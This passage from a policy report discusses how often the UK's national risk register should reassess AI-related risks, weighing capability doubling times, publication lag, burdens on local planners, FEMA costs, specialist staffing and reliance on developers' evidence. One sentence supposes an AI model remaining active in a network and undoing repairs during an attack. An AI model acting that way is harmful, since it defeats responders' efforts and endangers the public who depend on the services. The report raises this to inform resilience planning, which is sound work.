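| 4-fold | 9 months | None short enough | None short enough | 5 months |
| 8-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 8-fold | 9 months | None short enough | 3 months | 12 months |

The UK's recent 18-month interval is acceptable in only one of these 15 cases, which combines a short lag, slow progress and the highest tolerance. If the lag is nine months, similar to that of the 2023 register, and the doubling time is four months, an 18-month interval means tolerating more than 100-fold growth.

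The publication lag matters as much as the interval. At a four-month doubling time, capability grows almost fivefold during a nine-month lag, so a planner who tolerates fourfold growth would find every edition out of date on the day it appeared. Publishing more often would not help unless officials also shortened the lag. Organisations with access to the classified NSRA may see a new rating almost immediately. With no lag, the same planner could accept an interval of eight months, and the roughly six-monthly cycles that departments seemed to be following in 2025 would be short enough.

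There is no scientific way to choose the tolerance, k, but the UK's likelihood scale, whose columns each span a fivefold range, offers a starting point. If the likelihood of an attack rose in proportion to AI capability, a score in the middle of the scale would have to change by the time capability had grown fivefold. With k set at four, officials would review the risk shortly before then.

The proportion is only an assumption, and the rule's most important omission is the difference between capability and risk. A task horizon four times as long might leave the danger to the water supply unchanged if water companies had fixed their systems or no attacker was interested. The danger could also rise sharply when capability did not change, for example if someone released a strong model without safeguards. The rule therefore sets a date for reviewing the evidence but gives no reason to expect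 that the rating will need to change.

It also assumes that progress is smooth and that the doubling time is known. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so with k = 4 and a three-month lag, the longest interval could be anything from 4 to 7.5 months.

The rule is too strict, however, for officials who allow for progress in their ratings. Suppose an official expected capability to double every seven months and it actually doubled every four. The official's error would grow much more slowly than capability itself, and would take almost 19 months to reach a factor of four:

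2 / (1/4 − 1/7) ≈ 18.7 months

After subtracting three months for the lag, the official could wait nearly 16 months between reviews. A department that published its expectations about AI could therefore justify a longer interval than one that rated each attack on the assumption that AI models would not improve. Outsiders could also check whether events still matched the forecast.

### Local planners need stability

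Frequent revision could cause trouble for county emergency planners, who are among the people the register is meant to help. They write plans, train staff and run exercises around a scenario, and could not do this properly if it changed every quarter.

American emergency managers have moved towards longer intervals. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to recommend that communities assess their threats and hazards every year, but changed this to every three years, according to Riecker's *An Updated Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201 (THIRA/SPR)*. FEMA also extended the interval for states' disaster mitigation plans from three years to five, partly to reduce the burden on states and partly to match the local schedule.

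These assessments cover all hazards, most of which change slowly, so they are weak evidence of how often to review AI risks. They are better evidence of how much revision local bodies can cope with. A rolling review could stay within that limit by updating a scenario's likelihood separately from the scenario itself. Central government would update the likelihood of a cyber attack on a water company as often as needed, but would change the scenario only if the expected damage had changed, so local planners could ignore most updates.

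### Planning for consequences instead of causes

Some emergency planners would argue that they hardly need updates about AI, because a hospital that can run for a week without telecommunications is prepared for an outage whether the cause is a storm, a foreign government or a runaway AI model. The UK already plans for consequences that different risks share where it can. In the US, FEMA's *CPG 201* (2020) similarly organises preparations around 32 core capabilities that communities use against many different threats and hazards.

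The best argument against frequent revision is probably that if preparations work for any cause, an error in the likelihood of one cause does less damage, and officials can spend their time on backup systems instead of estimating percentages. Such preparations also suit a subject on which experts disagree so much. The Federation of American Scientists includes redundancy and crisis response among recommendations designed to hold up across different views of AI's future.

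AI could change the consequences of an emergency as well as its causes. Plans for a local emergency usually rely on help from neighbouring areas, but an AI-assisted attacker might hit many areas at once. Planners estimate repair times for storm damage assuming that the storm is over, whereas an AI model still active in the network could undo the repairs. Likelihood also matters when a hospital decides how many days of backup to pay for. Backup systems do nothing to stop an attack, which is why the Federation warns in *Converging Risks* that resilience should not become an excuse for neglecting risks that governments could prevent.

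Officials planning for consequences could therefore start each review by asking whether an AI-driven failure could now last longer, spread further or hit more places at once than existing plans allow for, rather than how likely such a failure has become. They would probably answer "no" in most quarters, and those reviews would be short.

### How much expert time would it take?

FEMA's figures give some idea of what a regular assessment costs. States, cities and tribes that receive certain federal grants must report each year on their risks and preparedness. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice proposing to extend this requirement, estimates that 256 bodies will spend 88,779 hours a year on the work at a cost of $5,553,127, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Surveys States on Disaster Prep*. That is about $21,700 and 347 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's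 time. Doing all of the work every quarter could cost up to four times as much.

An AI review would cover far fewer risks than the full register, but it could still add a lot of work. Suppose that ten of the 95 risks in the UK register depend heavily on AI. Reassessing those ten every quarter would take 40 assessments a year. A full edition every 18 months takes about 63 a year, so the AI review would increase the workload by more than 60% if officials started from scratch each time. They could avoid most of this by first checking whether any relevant evidence had changed, then rescoring only the affected risks.

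Duplicate requests are easier to avoid. American communities fill in two separate risk assessments that involve similar people and overlapping data. FEMA (2024) called this a "significant burden" and, drawing on recommendations from RAND, proposed aligning the two timetables. A new AI review would create the same burden if it asked departments for information they had already entered in the NSRA. Egan and colleagues suggest sending all reports through one group to avoid this duplication.

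AI specialists may be harder to find than money. The US agency that then housed the government's AI testers offered evaluation staff at most $164,000 a year in its 2025 budget. OpenAI was advertising a similar job in November 2025 at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares, according to Egan and colleagues. They also discuss funding of $59.2 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, which would cover far more than writing reviews. That sum is about 0.05% of private investment in American AI companies in 2024.

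The UK could leave the ordinary quarterly check to a small permanent team and call on a reserve of outside specialists when a trigger is met. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would already have security clearance and could join at short notice in a crisis.

### Would ratings follow the headlines?

More frequent reviews give officials more chances to overreact. A department might raise a score after a frightening incident and lower it when press coverage fades, without learning much about the risk either time. The Federation warns that policymakers under time pressure in a crisis may act to escape uncertainty when they should be studying it, and that an expectation of speed can displace slower thinking.

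Test results can mislead in a similar way. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a fourfold rise in the measured task horizon from one model to the next could be partly or even mostly measurement error. A review that used k = 4 as a trigger would therefore have to rely on the trend across several models.

Officials could also wait until two consecutive reviews supported a change before altering a score, unless a predefined trigger had been met. On a quarterly schedule, this would add a further three-month delay. Requiring a written reason for each change would take less time and would let outside experts see whether a department had responded to new evidence or only to public concern.

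Infrequent reviews only partly avoid the problem. Officials who update a register every 18 months may also be influenced by events shortly before the deadline, and any resulting mistake stays in print for longer.

### Can reviewers rely on developers' evidence?

A faster review depends more on information that only developers have. Independent researchers can study a model after its release, but they cannot produce quarterly figures on how a company uses unreleased models. A company has an interest in how those figures look, and a government that publishes a rating based on them gives them some official credibility.

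Governments are trying to obtain their own evidence. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 directs national security officials to build a classified system for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. ARI wants government teams to test models and inspect companies' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms share the work, but acknowledges that no healthy market of such firms exists yet.

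Egan and colleagues would start with voluntary sharing and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want a plan ready for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing breaks down. The UK has less power over companies based mainly in California, and AISI's access depends on their cooperation.

This weakens a rolling review but is not a good reason to prefer a slow one, because the present register has to rely on much of the same evidence. Officials could state whether each judgement rests on AISI's own tests, a developer's claims or an independent audit. They could also lower the confidence rating when a developer refuses access, so that secrecy does not make a model look safer.

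### Will anyone act on the updates?

A quarterly rating may achieve little if budgets change once a year and plans change even less often. The Federation calls this "dashboard theater", meaning that officials watch indicators without connecting them to anything they can do. New US regulations typically take two to three years, according to Egan and colleagues, so a quarterly rating would be updated eight to twelve times before a rule based on it arrived.

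Some decisions can be much quicker. In 2024 the American cyber security agency gave federal departments two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw. Congress took just over a week to negotiate and pass its main COVID-19 relief package in March 2020. Egan and colleagues therefore recommend "policy playbooks", written in advance, that set out the government's powers to respond to various AI risks and how officials should keep key decision-makers informed. A UK playbook might require the NCSC to warn water companies within a day of a trigger and ask them to test their manual controls within a month.

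Quarterly reviews can also help with slow decisions, because those are still made on a particular date. Ministers already report to Parliament once a year, and Defence Online (2026) reported that the chief secretary to the prime minister gave the latest Annual Resilience Statement as the July 2026 register came out. Not counting the lag, ministers preparing a budget or a statement would have a judgement about AI that was at most three months old, compared with up to 18 months old under the present schedule.
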